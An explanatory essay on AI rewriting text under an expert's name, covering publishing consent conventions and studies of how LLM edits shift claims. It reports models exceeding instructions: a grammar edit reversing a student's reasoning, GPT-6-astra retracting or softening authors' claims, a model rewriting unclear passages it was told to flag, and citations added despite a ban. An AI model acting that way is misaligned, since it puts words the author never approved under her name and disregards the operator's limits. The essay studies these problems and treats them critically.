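# Attribution and consent when AI rewrites an expert's words under their name

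## How AI comes to rewrite text published under an expert's name

Scholars, reporters, doctors and expert witnesses publish text under their own names, and readers trust the text partly because of the name. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text by predicting what comes next, now do some of the writing. They can correct an expert's grammar, shorten a paper to a paragraph, rewrite a news story for another audience or draft a whole piece from notes. The expert's name generally stays on the result, whether or not the expert asked for the change.

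The named expert is the person whose name appears on the published text. The operator is whoever tells the AI to rewrite it, and may be the expert, an editor, a publisher or an outside company. The tool maker is the company that builds the model or the writing product based on it, and is usually neither the expert nor the operator.

People arguing about such rewriting can easily confuse whether the new wording is accurate with whether the named expert agreed to it. An expert can agree to a sentence that is wrong, and a publisher can make a good correction that the expert never hears about.

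An invented example shows what is at stake. An epidemiologist writes:

> In our sample of 212 men over 60, the drug was associated with fewer falls.

The AI returns:

> The drug reduces falls in older adults.

The new sentence is shorter and arguably reads better, but it makes a different claim, in three respects:

- Association has become cause. The original reports only that men who took the drug fell less often, and perhaps doctors gave it to the fitter men. "Reduces" credits the drug.
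- The sample has become a general population. The 212 people are gone, and the present tense turns a result into a standing fact.
- The men have become adults. A woman of 70 could reasonably think the finding applies to her, though the study included no women.

Meaning drift is a change in a text's claims, or in how firmly they are stated, that happens during rewording. An obvious example is a change to a hedge, a word such as "may" or "suggests" that limits how firmly the writer makes a claim. A spell-checker wouldn't flag the change, so someone who knows the study has to read the new sentence. Whether that happens depends on who is running the AI and what customs they follow.

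### Copyediting, proofs and ghostwriting

Publishers were altering authors' words long before LLMs, and they developed conventions for doing it. People mostly judge AI rewriting against these.

The process starts with copyediting, which Tomlinson (2024) described for first-time authors in *What are queries, and how should an author respond?*, on the website of the CIEP, a British body for editors and proofreaders. The copyeditor corrects small, uncontroversial errors in things like spelling and punctuation without asking. They send the author a query about anything they can't resolve alone and any change that needs the author's agreement. For example, they might ask whether the author meant "moot" rather than "mute", or what the sixth variable is when the text mentions six but lists five. The author answers each query in writing and shouldn't make unmarked changes, so both sides have a record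 of who decided what.

The system depends on the copyeditor noticing when a meaning is in doubt. A competent copyeditor who wanted to write "reduces" in the falls sentence would first ask whether the epidemiologist meant to claim a cause. Baron (2024), in *AI Editing*, found that the AI tools of 2023 and 2024 didn't do this. Baron trains editors at AsiaEdit, a company that edits papers for researchers across Asia, and had spent over a year testing ChatGPT and similar products. Where a human editor would leave a comment about an unclear passage, the tools guessed what the author meant, often in a fluent sentence with nothing to mark it as a guess. AsiaEdit sells human editing, and Baron was frank that AI threatens the trade, so the finding deserves some caution. The tools are also old now. An operator can instruct a current model to list the passages it finds unclear and leave them unchanged,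 but has to think of doing so.

After copyediting, the publisher typesets the text and sends the author a proof, the edited version in its final layout, to check before publication. *Clearance of Manuscripts*, from the social-work publisher NASW Press, describes a similar check of the edited manuscript, called "clearance". NASW Press asks authors, among other things, "Does the editing reflect the original intent and meaning?", which is close to an ideal test for meaning drift. It also warns them that they will probably get no other chance to make changes.

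Other publishers also limit authors' corrections at this stage. At one Cambridge University Press journal, authors have a week to answer the copyeditor's queries. At proof stage they may correct only essential typographical or factual errors, and the publisher can charge them for corrections that aren't typographical. Elsevier's 2019 help page for reference works, *Proofing*, says that authors don't usually see the revised proof. These limits are poorly suited to an edit that has reworded every paragraph, because they make sense only when misprints are all that's left to find. The epidemiologist could probably get "was associated with" back as a factual correction, but she would have a weaker case for restoring a carefully placed qualification that the publisher regards as a matter of style.

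In medicine, approving the text is part of being its author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) issues recommendations for medical journals, and its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions for authorship. An author must contribute substantially to the research, help draft or critically review the paper, approve the version to be published, and agree to answer for the work. A byline therefore implies that the person it names has approved the text. Someone who only helped with the writing or language is named in the acknowledgments.

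In ghostwriting, the named person may not have written a word, but they commission the words, see them and accept them as their own. The main rule is that they approve the text. *More Codes of Ethics*, a University of Arkansas textbook chapter for media students, explains that a public relations writer may invent a quotation for an executive who never spoke it and then ask the executive to approve it.

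Gallicano, Brett and Hopp (2013), in *Is ghost blogging like speechwriting?*, surveyed 291 members of the Public Relations Society of America about blogs that somebody else writes for an executive. A large majority accepted the practice even when readers weren't told, provided that the content came from the executive and the executive approved it. Slightly more than half accepted ghostwritten comments on the blog, and about a third opposed them. Respondents who did ghost blogging were much more likely to approve of it. The survey measured only practitioners' views of their own profession, so it can't show whether readers feel deceived.

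Gallicano and colleagues also pointed out that a politician who delivers a ghostwritten speech has to say the words aloud, and so has at least gone through them. A blog post has no such built-in check, and neither does a paragraph that an LLM drafted and the expert pasted in.

Medical writers are stricter about telling readers who helped with a paper. The *Ghostwriting Positioning Statement* of the European Medical Writers Association (EMWA) allows a professional writer to help a named author prepare a paper. The writer should try to make sure that all the named authors approve the final version, and the acknowledgments should openly name the writer and whoever paid for the work. If readers learn neither who wrote the paper nor who funded the writing, EMWA calls it ghostwriting and condemns it. Both professions hold that the named person must approve the words, but they disagree about whether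 readers must know of the help.

How to classify AI drafting is still unsettled. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), an early study of personalized AI writing, found that people did not feel they owned the text an AI had produced for them, yet still declared themselves its authors. In this they seem similar to a ghostwriter's clients. But the comparison works only when the named person ordered the text, and often someone else orders it.

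### Four arrangements

The simplest case is the expert who uses AI on her own work. The epidemiologist pastes her sentence into a chatbot and gets the new one back. She sees the result before anyone else and can reject it, so nobody has altered her words against her will. The risk is that she doesn't read the new sentence closely, or reads it closely and still misses the change.

A publisher may object even when the writer chose to use AI. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of incidents in the trade paper Press Gazette, records that the Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it. The Australian news site Crikey took down a series of pieces because their writer had used ChatGPT in editing, against the site's strict policy. Both disputes were over what the outlet allowed.

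A publisher can also run AI over the expert's text before publication. Quite often, a contractor hired for copyediting and typesetting runs it instead. Production staff may or may not look at the output. If the publisher sends a proof, the author sees the output then and can ask for corrections, but the publisher or contractor makes them.

Authors who ask for corrections don't always get them. In Daily Nous' *Problems with Publishers Moving to AI-Based Production*, the philosopher Harry R. Lloyd wrote that Straive, a production company that offers AI-based services and works for the publisher Springer Nature, removed entire paragraphs from his articles and replaced the pronoun "one" with the numeral "1". He said one article for the journal *Synthese* went through six rounds of proofs and still came out with errors. Under the post, an anonymous assistant professor reported sending in 47 corrections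 to a third proof and getting back a fourth that looked the same.

It is unclear how much of this AI did. Lloyd blamed the company, and it was largely commenters who inferred that an LLM had done the damage. One of them, who was publishing a book elsewhere, thought a human editor out of their depth was the more likely explanation in that case. The difference may not matter much to the author, since the remedy is the same. Another commenter suggested that journals send a list of every change with the proof, so that authors needn't compare the two versions line by line. That seems a good idea for human copyediting too.

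In the third arrangement, the expert approves an article, and after it is published, the publisher or a platform that hosts it uses an LLM to produce a derivative version. This is a new text made from the attributed one, such as a summary, a question-and-answer box or a version for another audience. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) offers AI summaries of up to 400 words on its article pages, according to the University of Latvia Library's *ACM Digital Library AI Summary and AI Podcasts*. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* describes how editors at the McClatchy newspaper chain can use AI to generate summaries of reporters' stories and versions for different audiences.

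The publisher or platform is the operator here, and an editor may check the result. The expert may well not see it before readers do, because the conventions of copyediting and proofs cover only the original article. Only the operator can correct the derivative version. The epidemiologist's paper could include her careful sentence in full below a box stating that the drug reduces falls in older adults, and a reader who stops at the box will take that as her finding. For medical journals, ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* makes editors responsible for the accuracy of such extras, including patient summaries and podcasts, but doesn't require them to ask the author.

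Finally, an outsider can attach an expert's name to words the expert had no part in. Grammarly's Expert Review did this by putting real people's names to AI-generated writing advice. A false quotation does the same. Tobitt reported that The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as saying words that actually came from an AI-generated summary of his views. This could also happen to any epidemiologist a newspaper quotes. The outsider is the operator and sees the words first, so the person named can't check them before publication and can only complain afterwards.

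Experts quoted in news stories often have no right of approval, because journalists have principled reasons for not showing sources a story in advance. According to the University of Arkansas chapter, a news reporter shouldn't let a source review the whole story, since this would compromise the reporter's independence. A quoted expert is instead protected by the rule that the words between quotation marks are the words she used. If an AI paraphrase ends up between the marks, she loses that protection and has no other. The boundary between quotations and derivative versions also blurs, since a summary of an expert's real views becomes a fabricated quotation as soon as someone adds quotation marks.

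### Notice, approval and disclosure

In disputes about all four arrangements, people tend to use "consent" and "transparency" loosely, so it helps to separate three acts. Notice means telling the named expert that AI has changed or will change the text. Approval means the expert agrees to the exact wording before publication. Disclosure means telling readers that AI was used, and for what.

Suppose a journal emails the epidemiologist to say it now copyedits with an LLM, which gives her notice. If she then reads "The drug reduces falls in older adults" in the proof and accepts it, she has given approval. A line about AI editing in the published article would give readers disclosure, but none of these steps corrects the error in the sentence.

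Official guidance doesn't always distinguish these. ICMJE says journals that use AI for copyediting "should disclose this in their information to authors". In the terms above, this is general notice. A sentence on the journal's web page would seem to satisfy it, even if nobody told a particular author what happened to a particular paragraph. In January 2026, ICMJE expanded its AI guidance with a new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* (ICMJE, 2026). ICMJE now asks authors, reviewers, editors and publishers to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose, at any stage of the editorial process. It doesn't specify whether publishers should disclose this to the author, to readers or to both.

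Notice, approval and disclosure can each occur without the others. The ghostwritten executive blog has approval but no disclosure. A clearly labeled AI summary that nobody sent to the author has disclosure without notice or approval. A McClatchy reporter complained to the Columbia Journalism Review that the company had published an AI test using staff's work and "we weren't informed of it whatsoever" beforehand. A label for readers wouldn't have addressed that complaint, which was about notice.

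Contracts complicate consent further, because an author can give permission long before there is any wording to approve. *On Hachette's Internal Use of AI*, an essay on Substack, quotes a clause from recent contracts at the American publisher Knopf. The clause lets Knopf use the book with AI tools it controls, for purposes that include indexing and "generating book club questions". An author who signs this has had some notice and has permitted the practice, but hasn't seen any of the questions.

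## What a single AI edit does to the meaning of a text

An author who permits AI editing in advance has to hope that it won't change their claims. Whether a single edit does so depends mostly on what the operator asks for. LLMs told only to polish a paragraph leave most claims as they were. They change more when asked to improve the text, act on feedback or satisfy reviewers, and occasionally they reverse a claim. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies that seem at first to contradict each other.

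### Essays about money and self-driving cars

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment on writing with an LLM and another on editing. In the first, 100 native English speakers in the United States were asked to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had to write alone, and the other 55 could use gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked. Of those 55, 28 let it write little or none of the essay, which left 27 heavy users.

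The researchers then had another LLM judge whether each essay took a side or stayed neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among people who wrote alone. For example, if a third of the people writing alone had stayed neutral, this increase would mean about 15 neutral essays from the 27 heavy users instead of nine. Compared with people who wrote alone, heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

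The experiment can't establish that the LLM diluted people's opinions. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how heavily to use it. People with no strong view about money, or little desire to write an essay, probably relied on the LLM more, and they might have written something neutral anyway. A cleaner test would compare all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't. The difference would presumably shrink, since the light users' essays looked much like those written alone. The heavy users also had the LLM draft an essay, which is quite different from having it edit a finished text.

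The same goes for a third part of the study, on peer reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers, each of which had one review written by a person and one that a detector classed as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores (4.43 against 4.13 on average) and commented more on reproducibility and less on clarity. These expert judgments, submitted in the reviewer's name, apply different criteria from the ones human reviewers use. But there is no human draft to compare each one with, so nobody can say what the reviewer would have written.

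The editing experiment used essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, for or against self-driving cars. Each student received an expert's comments and revised their own essay. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to three LLMs (gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku). They used five instructions, which the paper describes as general revision, minimal edits, grammar, completion and expansion. This let them compare the LLMs' edits to each essay with the student's own revisions.

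One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude-haiku, told to revise for grammar, made changes that grammar didn't require. It rewrote the reason as "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, but removed "perhaps" and added the condition "until we can implement them efficiently". In the revised version, the student gives a reason in favor of the cars but concludes against them.

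Another student discussed the objections to self-driving cars at some length before concluding in favor of the cars. GPT-5-mini, asked for a general revision, cut most of the objections and wrote that "a careful assessment shows" the benefits outweigh the risks, though the draft hadn't mentioned any assessment. The edit to the invented sentence about falls made the same kind of change, turning a cautious finding into an unqualified one.

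These examples show what can happen but not how often, because the researchers picked them. Abdulhai and colleagues write that LLMs "frequently" changed a student's conclusion even when editing for grammar, but they give no count of altered conclusions. Instead, they measured how much each essay changed as a whole.

### Measuring how far a text has moved

Their main tool was the sentence embedding. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, used as the coordinates of a point. Developers train the model to place texts with similar meanings close together. For example, "the trial was stopped early" and "they ended the study ahead of schedule" should get nearby points, although they share almost no words. The distance between the points for a draft and its revision is an estimate of how much the meaning has changed.

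Abdulhai and colleagues computed such points for every essay before and after revision and plotted them along the two directions in which the essays differed most. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in many different directions. The LLMs' revisions generally moved them further and in roughly the same direction, into a region where no student's essay had been.

Embeddings capture style as well as meaning, so a long arrow on the plot could reflect a changed conclusion, a changed tone or both. In general revisions, the LLMs cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives. Such changes to an essay will shift its embedding even if its argument stays the same.

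Embedding similarity can also stay high when an edit changes a text's claims, so a score close to 1 is poor evidence that the text makes them as firmly as before. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers to sound less confident while keeping the scientific content. Hedges rose from 1.5 to 13.6 per 1,000 words, but the average similarity between original and rewritten passages was still 0.998, where 1 means identical. This was partly because more than half of the sentences hadn't changed. AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, was more sensitive to the edits. It gave the rewrites 0.895, and 0.935 once the researchers had removed the words expressing doubt or certainty.

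The other main measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), ignores meaning altogether and compares how often each word occurs. Let *p* be a word's share of all the words in the first text, *q* its share in the second, and *m* the average of *p* and *q*. Then, adding up over every word that occurs in either text:

> JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

A word missing from one text adds nothing to that text's sum. The result is 0 if both texts use the same words equally often, and 1 if they share no words.

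A revision changes the draft "Coffee may improve memory" to "Coffee does improve memory". Each word makes up a quarter of its text. For each word, *p* is its share of the draft, *q* is its share of the revision, and *m* is the average of the two. For "coffee", "improve" and "memory", all three are ¼, so the logarithm is 0 and these words add nothing. "May" appears only in the draft, so *p* is ¼ and *m* is ⅛, which adds ¼ × log₂ 2 = ¼ to the draft's total. "Does" adds ¼ to the revision's total in the same way. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two totals, 0.25.

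Replacing "memory" with "recall" instead would also give 0.25, though it barely affects the claim. Changing "benefits outweigh drawbacks" to "drawbacks outweigh benefits" gives a divergence of 0. The divergence measures how much of an author's vocabulary was lost, but not whether the loss matters.

The figure for the students' own revisions was mostly 0.2–0.3. Claude-haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, the lowest average of the three models, and many of gpt-5-mini's were above 0.7. The charts label the averages "mean distance", which often means the square root of the divergence. If the researchers computed the square root, 0.476 corresponds to a divergence of about 0.23, but the students' figures shrink even more in proportion, so the LLMs still replaced far more words than the students did.

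### What the LLMs were actually told

The paper's descriptions of the instructions are a little misleading. The prompt for "minimal edits" told the LLM to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which an editor wouldn't call minimal. This produced drastic changes. When the models were given the expert's comments, the average distance was between 0.57 and 0.62 for all three, more than for claude-haiku's general revisions. These figures are therefore weak evidence of what happens when someone asks for a light edit.

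The comments are a bigger problem because they dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. An LLM that is told to revise for grammar but also given a list of complaints about the argument has conflicting instructions. The new condition in the claude-haiku example could well be a response to a comment about content.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the grammar instruction without the comments. On one of their embeddings, gemini-2.5-flash shifted the essays by 0.012 without the comments and 0.033 with them, and gpt-5-mini shifted them by 0.013 and 0.042. So about two-thirds of the shift in these "grammar" edits appeared only when the LLM also had feedback on content. This is fairly reassuring for an expert who pastes in a paragraph and asks only for grammar corrections, but less so for one who also pastes in a reviewer's report.

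All the models in the study were small, and their makers have since released more capable ones. Models may also rewrite student op-eds more heavily than a specialist's prose. Finding out whether the same thing happens to research papers in 2026 would require testing current models on them.

### Polishing a paper and defending it

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested how twelve models rewrote 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers. The papers predate ChatGPT, so the claims were the researchers' own. The models were eight versions of OpenAI's GPT, from GPT-4o to GPT-6-astra, plus two Claude models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. Each model received only the paragraph and a note of where in the paper it came from. The standard instruction was to revise the paragraph "so that it holds up under peer review".

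Unlike embeddings, their measures deal with claims directly. In sentence coding, another LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, checks every sentence of the rewrite against the original paragraph and looks for unsupported qualifications. It counts a sentence as one if the sentence

- states what the results do not show,
- raises a doubt that the original didn't contain, or
- confines a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them.

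In claim tracking, the same LLM first lists the claims in the original, 482 in all. It then marks each one as kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. Weakened and limited claims count as softened. A claim counts as retracted if the rewrite says it doesn't hold, hasn't been shown or holds only in a narrower form.

With the standard instruction, GPT-6-astra retracted 7.9% of the claims and softened 38%. None of the other 11 models retracted more than 1%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and GPT-4o 15%. GPT-6-astra also added about one unsupported qualification per 100 words, while the original paragraphs contained almost none (0.04 per 100 words). When the instruction was simply to polish the paragraph, GPT-6-astra's versions contained 0.03 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, and the other models' rates were similar.

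Liao and colleagues then varied the request. These are the results for GPT-6-astra, from separate runs whose prompts also banned new results and citations:

| Request | Claims retracted | Claims softened |
|---|---|---|
| Polish it | 0.2% | 9% |
| Maximize the chances of acceptance | 0.8% | 20% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 3.1% | 31% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 6.0% | 33% |
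| Make it scientifically accurate | 6.6% | 31% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 9.5% | 33% |

The request for scientific accuracy is the most troubling one in the table because it sounds harmless. An editor at a publisher could easily put it in a standard prompt without meaning to change what authors conclude. The model is given only one paragraph, so it can't check the claim against the data and tends to weaken it.

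Even polishing softened 3–11% of claims across the six models in this part of the study. The paragraphs contained about six claims each, so a rate of 9% means about one softened claim in every two paragraphs. Some of these changes will be trivial, but an author can't tell which without reading them all.

The effect grew when the model criticized the text before revising it. In each of three rounds in another experiment, the model listed the paragraph's weaknesses as a peer reviewer and then revised it in response. After the first round, GPT-6-astra had retracted 25.3% of the original claims, GPT-5.6-sol 18.3%, GPT-5.5 10.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 only 1.2%. GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.5 had retracted almost nothing when they rewrote the paragraph once without a review.

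Retractions did not rise steadily over two more rounds, and GPT-6-astra's rate had fallen to 17.4% by the third. The share of claims dropped from the text did rise, from 7–9% after one round to 24–30% after three, for Claude as well as the GPT versions, even though the paragraphs grew to two or three times their original length. In later rounds, Claude also cited architectures published after the paper, despite an instruction not to add citations. When the models only polished the text three times in a row, retractions stayed at about 0.2%.

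An LLM did the coding behind these percentages, and Liao and colleagues tested it by planting sentences of known types in the original paragraphs. It caught 97% of the planted qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other planted sentences. Those are good results, but the text around the planted sentences was unchanged, which probably made them easier to spot. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted a single change in how certain, frequent or precise a claim was, and asked four AI judges whether the meaning was still the same. When the surrounding prose had also been rewritten, the judges' rate of wrongly approving the change rose by 23 to 60 percentage points. A short checklist of what to look for lowered that rate by 24 to 76 points.

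The tasks differ, so these figures don't translate directly into an error rate for claim tracking. Still, Liao and colleagues found that other LLMs disagreed with their own about which claims the rewrites had retracted, though all of them ranked GPT-6-astra first. The ranking and the contrast between polishing and defending therefore look solid, but the exact 7.9% is much less reliable.

### Why both studies can be right

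The two studies largely agree when edits made under similar instructions are compared. In both, the LLM makes small changes when it has only the language to work on, and much larger ones when it also has criticism to respond to, whether from a writing expert or an imagined reviewer. A quick reading can miss this agreement, because one study seems to find that even a grammar edit distorts an essay, and the other that polishing is close to harmless.

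The use of newer models probably also explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o, an older model, added no unsupported qualifications either when it was only polishing. The same change of instruction affected some models far more than others, so an operator who switches models may get more or less drift from the same prompt.

Some of the remaining difference comes from what is being measured. A paragraph that keeps all its claims but loses its "I", its anecdotes and half its vocabulary would do badly in the essay study and well in claim tracking. Those losses do little harm to a methods section but can harm an opinion piece, which people read partly for the writer's voice.

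The two studies also found that meaning shifted in different directions. The edited student essays tended to be more favorable to self-driving cars, and at least one no longer included the word "perhaps". GPT-6-astra mostly made researchers sound less sure. An expert who checks only for exaggeration would miss the second kind of change.

### Correct changes that the author didn't make

A model may be right to retract a claim. Liao and colleagues had two computer science PhD students compare GPT-6-astra's treatment of 58 claims with the full papers. The claims came from the rewrites meant to address a reviewer's likely concerns, and included the 46 that the coder had marked as retracted. The students worked independently and were stricter than the coder about what counted as a retraction, and both saw one in only 18 cases. Both judged 13 of these retractions to be warranted and one to be unnecessary.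 Eight of the 18 concerned claims that the paper overstated or contradicted, and another eight concerned explanations of why a result had occurred. None concerned a claim that both students thought the paper supported.

In one paper, for instance, researchers wrote that their method did better on certain datasets because the texts were simpler. GPT-6-astra replied, in effect, that the comparison didn't separate text length from other differences between the datasets. Both students agreed, because nothing else in the paper did either.

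In another case the edit was wrong. Researchers had written that the journal *eLife* simplifies its research more in its lay summaries, and their readability scores confirmed it. GPT-6-astra, which hadn't seen the scores, wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". That is true, but the paper also relied on the scores.

The added qualifications did worse than the retractions. The two students checked 60 of them, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. A redundant qualification isn't false, but it can still harm the text. Four other PhD students read GPT-6-astra's rewrites without knowing where they came from. They found the defensive versions harder to read than the polished ones, and rated the authors' certainty at 3.4 out of 5 in the defensive versions and 4.4 in the polished ones. Four readers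 is a tiny sample, but most authors would presumably mind that readers attributed the lower confidence to them.

GPT-6-astra was often right about the science, at least when it withdrew a claim altogether, but that doesn't settle what the author thinks. In one of the repeated-review experiments, the original said that a network "has better stability properties", and the revision says "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties". The revision may be more defensible, but it is also a statement about the researchers. They had claimed exactly that before the model rewrote the paragraph, so the new statement becomes true only if they read it and agree.

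They might have good reasons not to. A paragraph's author knows the rest of the paper and usually much that was left out, such as failed runs and colleagues' results. Explanations are often judgments that the data don't settle, and researchers publish them partly so that others can challenge them. An editor who thinks an explanation goes too far can say so in a query, and the author may then give way, find better evidence or insist. If the AI makes the change without asking, the paper may become more accurate but misreport what its authors concluded, and the PhD students could judge only the accuracy.

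Authors who use AI to prepare for AI reviewers also have an incentive to leave the qualifications in. When Liao and colleagues deleted only the unsupported qualifications from the defensive versions, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by 0.82 points out of 10. But all six AI reviewers tested by Macharla Vasu and colleagues preferred confident versions of a paper to hesitant ones. The results may differ because the hedges in the first study often narrowed a specific claim to fit the evidence in a single paragraph, while those in the second made a whole paper sound hesitant without any change in its evidence. Either way, the author's score partly reflects how firmly the AI has worded the claims.

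### Hedging in published abstracts

If AI editing changes how firmly researchers write, the effect might be visible across the literature. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compares 44,946 papers from four machine-learning and language-technology conferences before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the abstracts, the frequency of ten hedges, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" hardly changed. Abstracts averaged 177 words, so hedges went from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four.

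Jang and colleagues think this is consistent with LLMs removing cautious wording. They argue that if the field had merely become more assertive, assertive words should have become more common too. That doesn't follow, because researchers can drop a "may" without adding a "prove". More importantly, the study compares earlier papers with later ones without identifying which had AI help, and much else changed between the two periods. The field grew, its topics shifted towards LLMs, and two of the four conferences appear only in the later group. The drop also occurs within each of the two conferences that appear in both groups, so the mix of conferences can't be the whole explanation, but the other changes could still be responsible.

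A rough calculation also suggests that AI editing is unlikely to be the only cause. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that LLMs had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied to all the later papers, and nothing else had changed, the modified abstracts would have had to lose nearly every hedge to account for the whole drop. The share in machine learning may well have been higher, especially by 2025, so AI could still explain a good part of the drop, but we can't tell how much from the correlation alone.

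Machine learning is also an unusual field in which to study hedges. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that hedges are nearly universal in most fields but less common in two of the journals it covers, *Fractal and Fractional* and *Electronics*, perhaps because formal mathematical results don't need them. Claims were weakest in the humanities and social sciences, so an edit that removes hedges would have more to remove there. In medicine, a lost "may" could affect how doctors treat people.

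### A comparison with a human copyeditor

None of these studies tests whether a person would have edited the same text better. In *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?*, August, Gray and colleagues (2026) compared how a professional copyeditor, the free version of Grammarly, and U-M GPT (the University of Michigan's private version of GPT-4o) edited eight paragraphs from two draft papers by Ugandan researchers in sexual and reproductive health. They wanted to find out whether AI could replace editing that many researchers in poorer countries can't afford.

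U-M GPT made 83 changes for readability. The research team judged that 61% of them improved the text, 24% made no real difference and 14% made it worse. The copyeditor made 21 such changes, of which 19 were improvements, and Grammarly made five, of which two were. U-M GPT also deleted ten pieces of key information from one of the papers, including citations and a reference to a table. Deleting a citation doesn't change the claim, but it can leave the author asserting on her own authority something she had attributed to somebody else.

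In the most relevant result, the copyeditor flagged seven unclear passages for the authors to clarify. U-M GPT flagged none, even though the prompt told it to flag unclear text rather than revise it. Instead, it revised such text according to its own interpretation. Baron had noticed earlier tools doing the same, but that could be blamed on the operator not asking them to flag unclear text.

The comparison somewhat favored the copyeditor. She had the whole paper to read, while U-M GPT received one paragraph at a time, and the people who rated the changes work with her. Eight paragraphs are also too few to give the percentages much weight. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might well follow the instruction and flag unclear passages. The copyeditor needed about four hours per paper, while U-M GPT took seconds, plus half an hour for the researchers to produce a document showing its changes.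 Without that document, an author would have had to compare the two versions herself to find the missing citations.

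## How errors build up when AI rewrites a text repeatedly

An LLM may rewrite the same text several times before a reader sees it. The epidemiologist might polish her paper with a chatbot before submitting it. The publisher's contractor then copyedits it with another model, the journal's website generates a summary, and a foreign news outlet translates the summary. Each model normally receives only the latest version. If the copyedit turns "was associated with" into "reduces", the next model receives a causal claim with no sign that the author reported only an association.

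Even before AI, errors spread from one retelling to the next. Sumner and colleagues (2014), whose results Kaliutau cites, examined news coverage of health studies that had found only correlations. When the university's press release overstated the causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. LLMs can pass on errors in the same way and can also add new ones at every step.

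### Testing edits by undoing them

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much 19 LLMs damaged documents over 20 successive edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and fiction.

A long series of edits is hard to score because there is usually no correct final version for comparison. The Microsoft researchers solved this by pairing every edit with its inverse. For example, the model splits the accounting ledger of a non-profit called Hack Club into separate files, one for each category of expense. Then, in a new session without access to the original, it merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference in content counts as an error.

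A program written for each domain does the comparison. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing it as 0.2 kg doesn't. The result is called the reconstruction score, or RS@k:

> RS@k = similarity between the original document and the document after k edits

Two edits make one round trip, so RS@20 is the score after ten round trips. Laban and colleagues ran ten round trips in each of 310 test environments, which consist of real documents and a set of editing tasks. These are some of the average scores, in percent:

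| Model | RS@2 | RS@10 | RS@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% after one round trip. At that rate, it would have kept about 72% after ten (0.968 to the tenth power), but it kept 80.9%. The same calculation for Claude 4.6 Opus gives 55%, against a real score of 73.1%. The losses therefore slow down, perhaps because the early round trips damage the parts a model handles badly. But they don't stop, and GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7% when the researchers extended the test to 100 edits.

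In individual runs, the damage usually came in a few large jumps, although it looks gradual in the averages. Drops of at least ten points in a single round trip accounted for about 80% of the total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's had at least one such drop. Several clean edits in a row therefore don't guarantee that the next one will be clean. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. An author might notice a missing paragraph more easily than an altered figure, because the alteration leaves no gap in the text.

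A short trial can also be misleading. A publisher who compared GPT 5 with Kimi K2.5 after one round trip would have found them about equally good, but Kimi finished almost 16 points ahead.

Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, and GPT 5.4's final score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. Document length made a much bigger difference. GPT 5.4 finished with 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. In English, those are roughly the lengths of a news story and a full research article.

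### What the scores mean for publishing

These figures probably overstate the damage that repeated copyediting would do. Copyediting doesn't involve splitting an article into files by topic and reassembling it, which the researchers found was harder for a model than making local changes. The score also depends on how the program weights each part of a document, and one badly wrong quantity can lower it a lot, so a 25-point loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the sentences are false. But a program that checks ingredients and quantities could easily fail to detect a missing "may".

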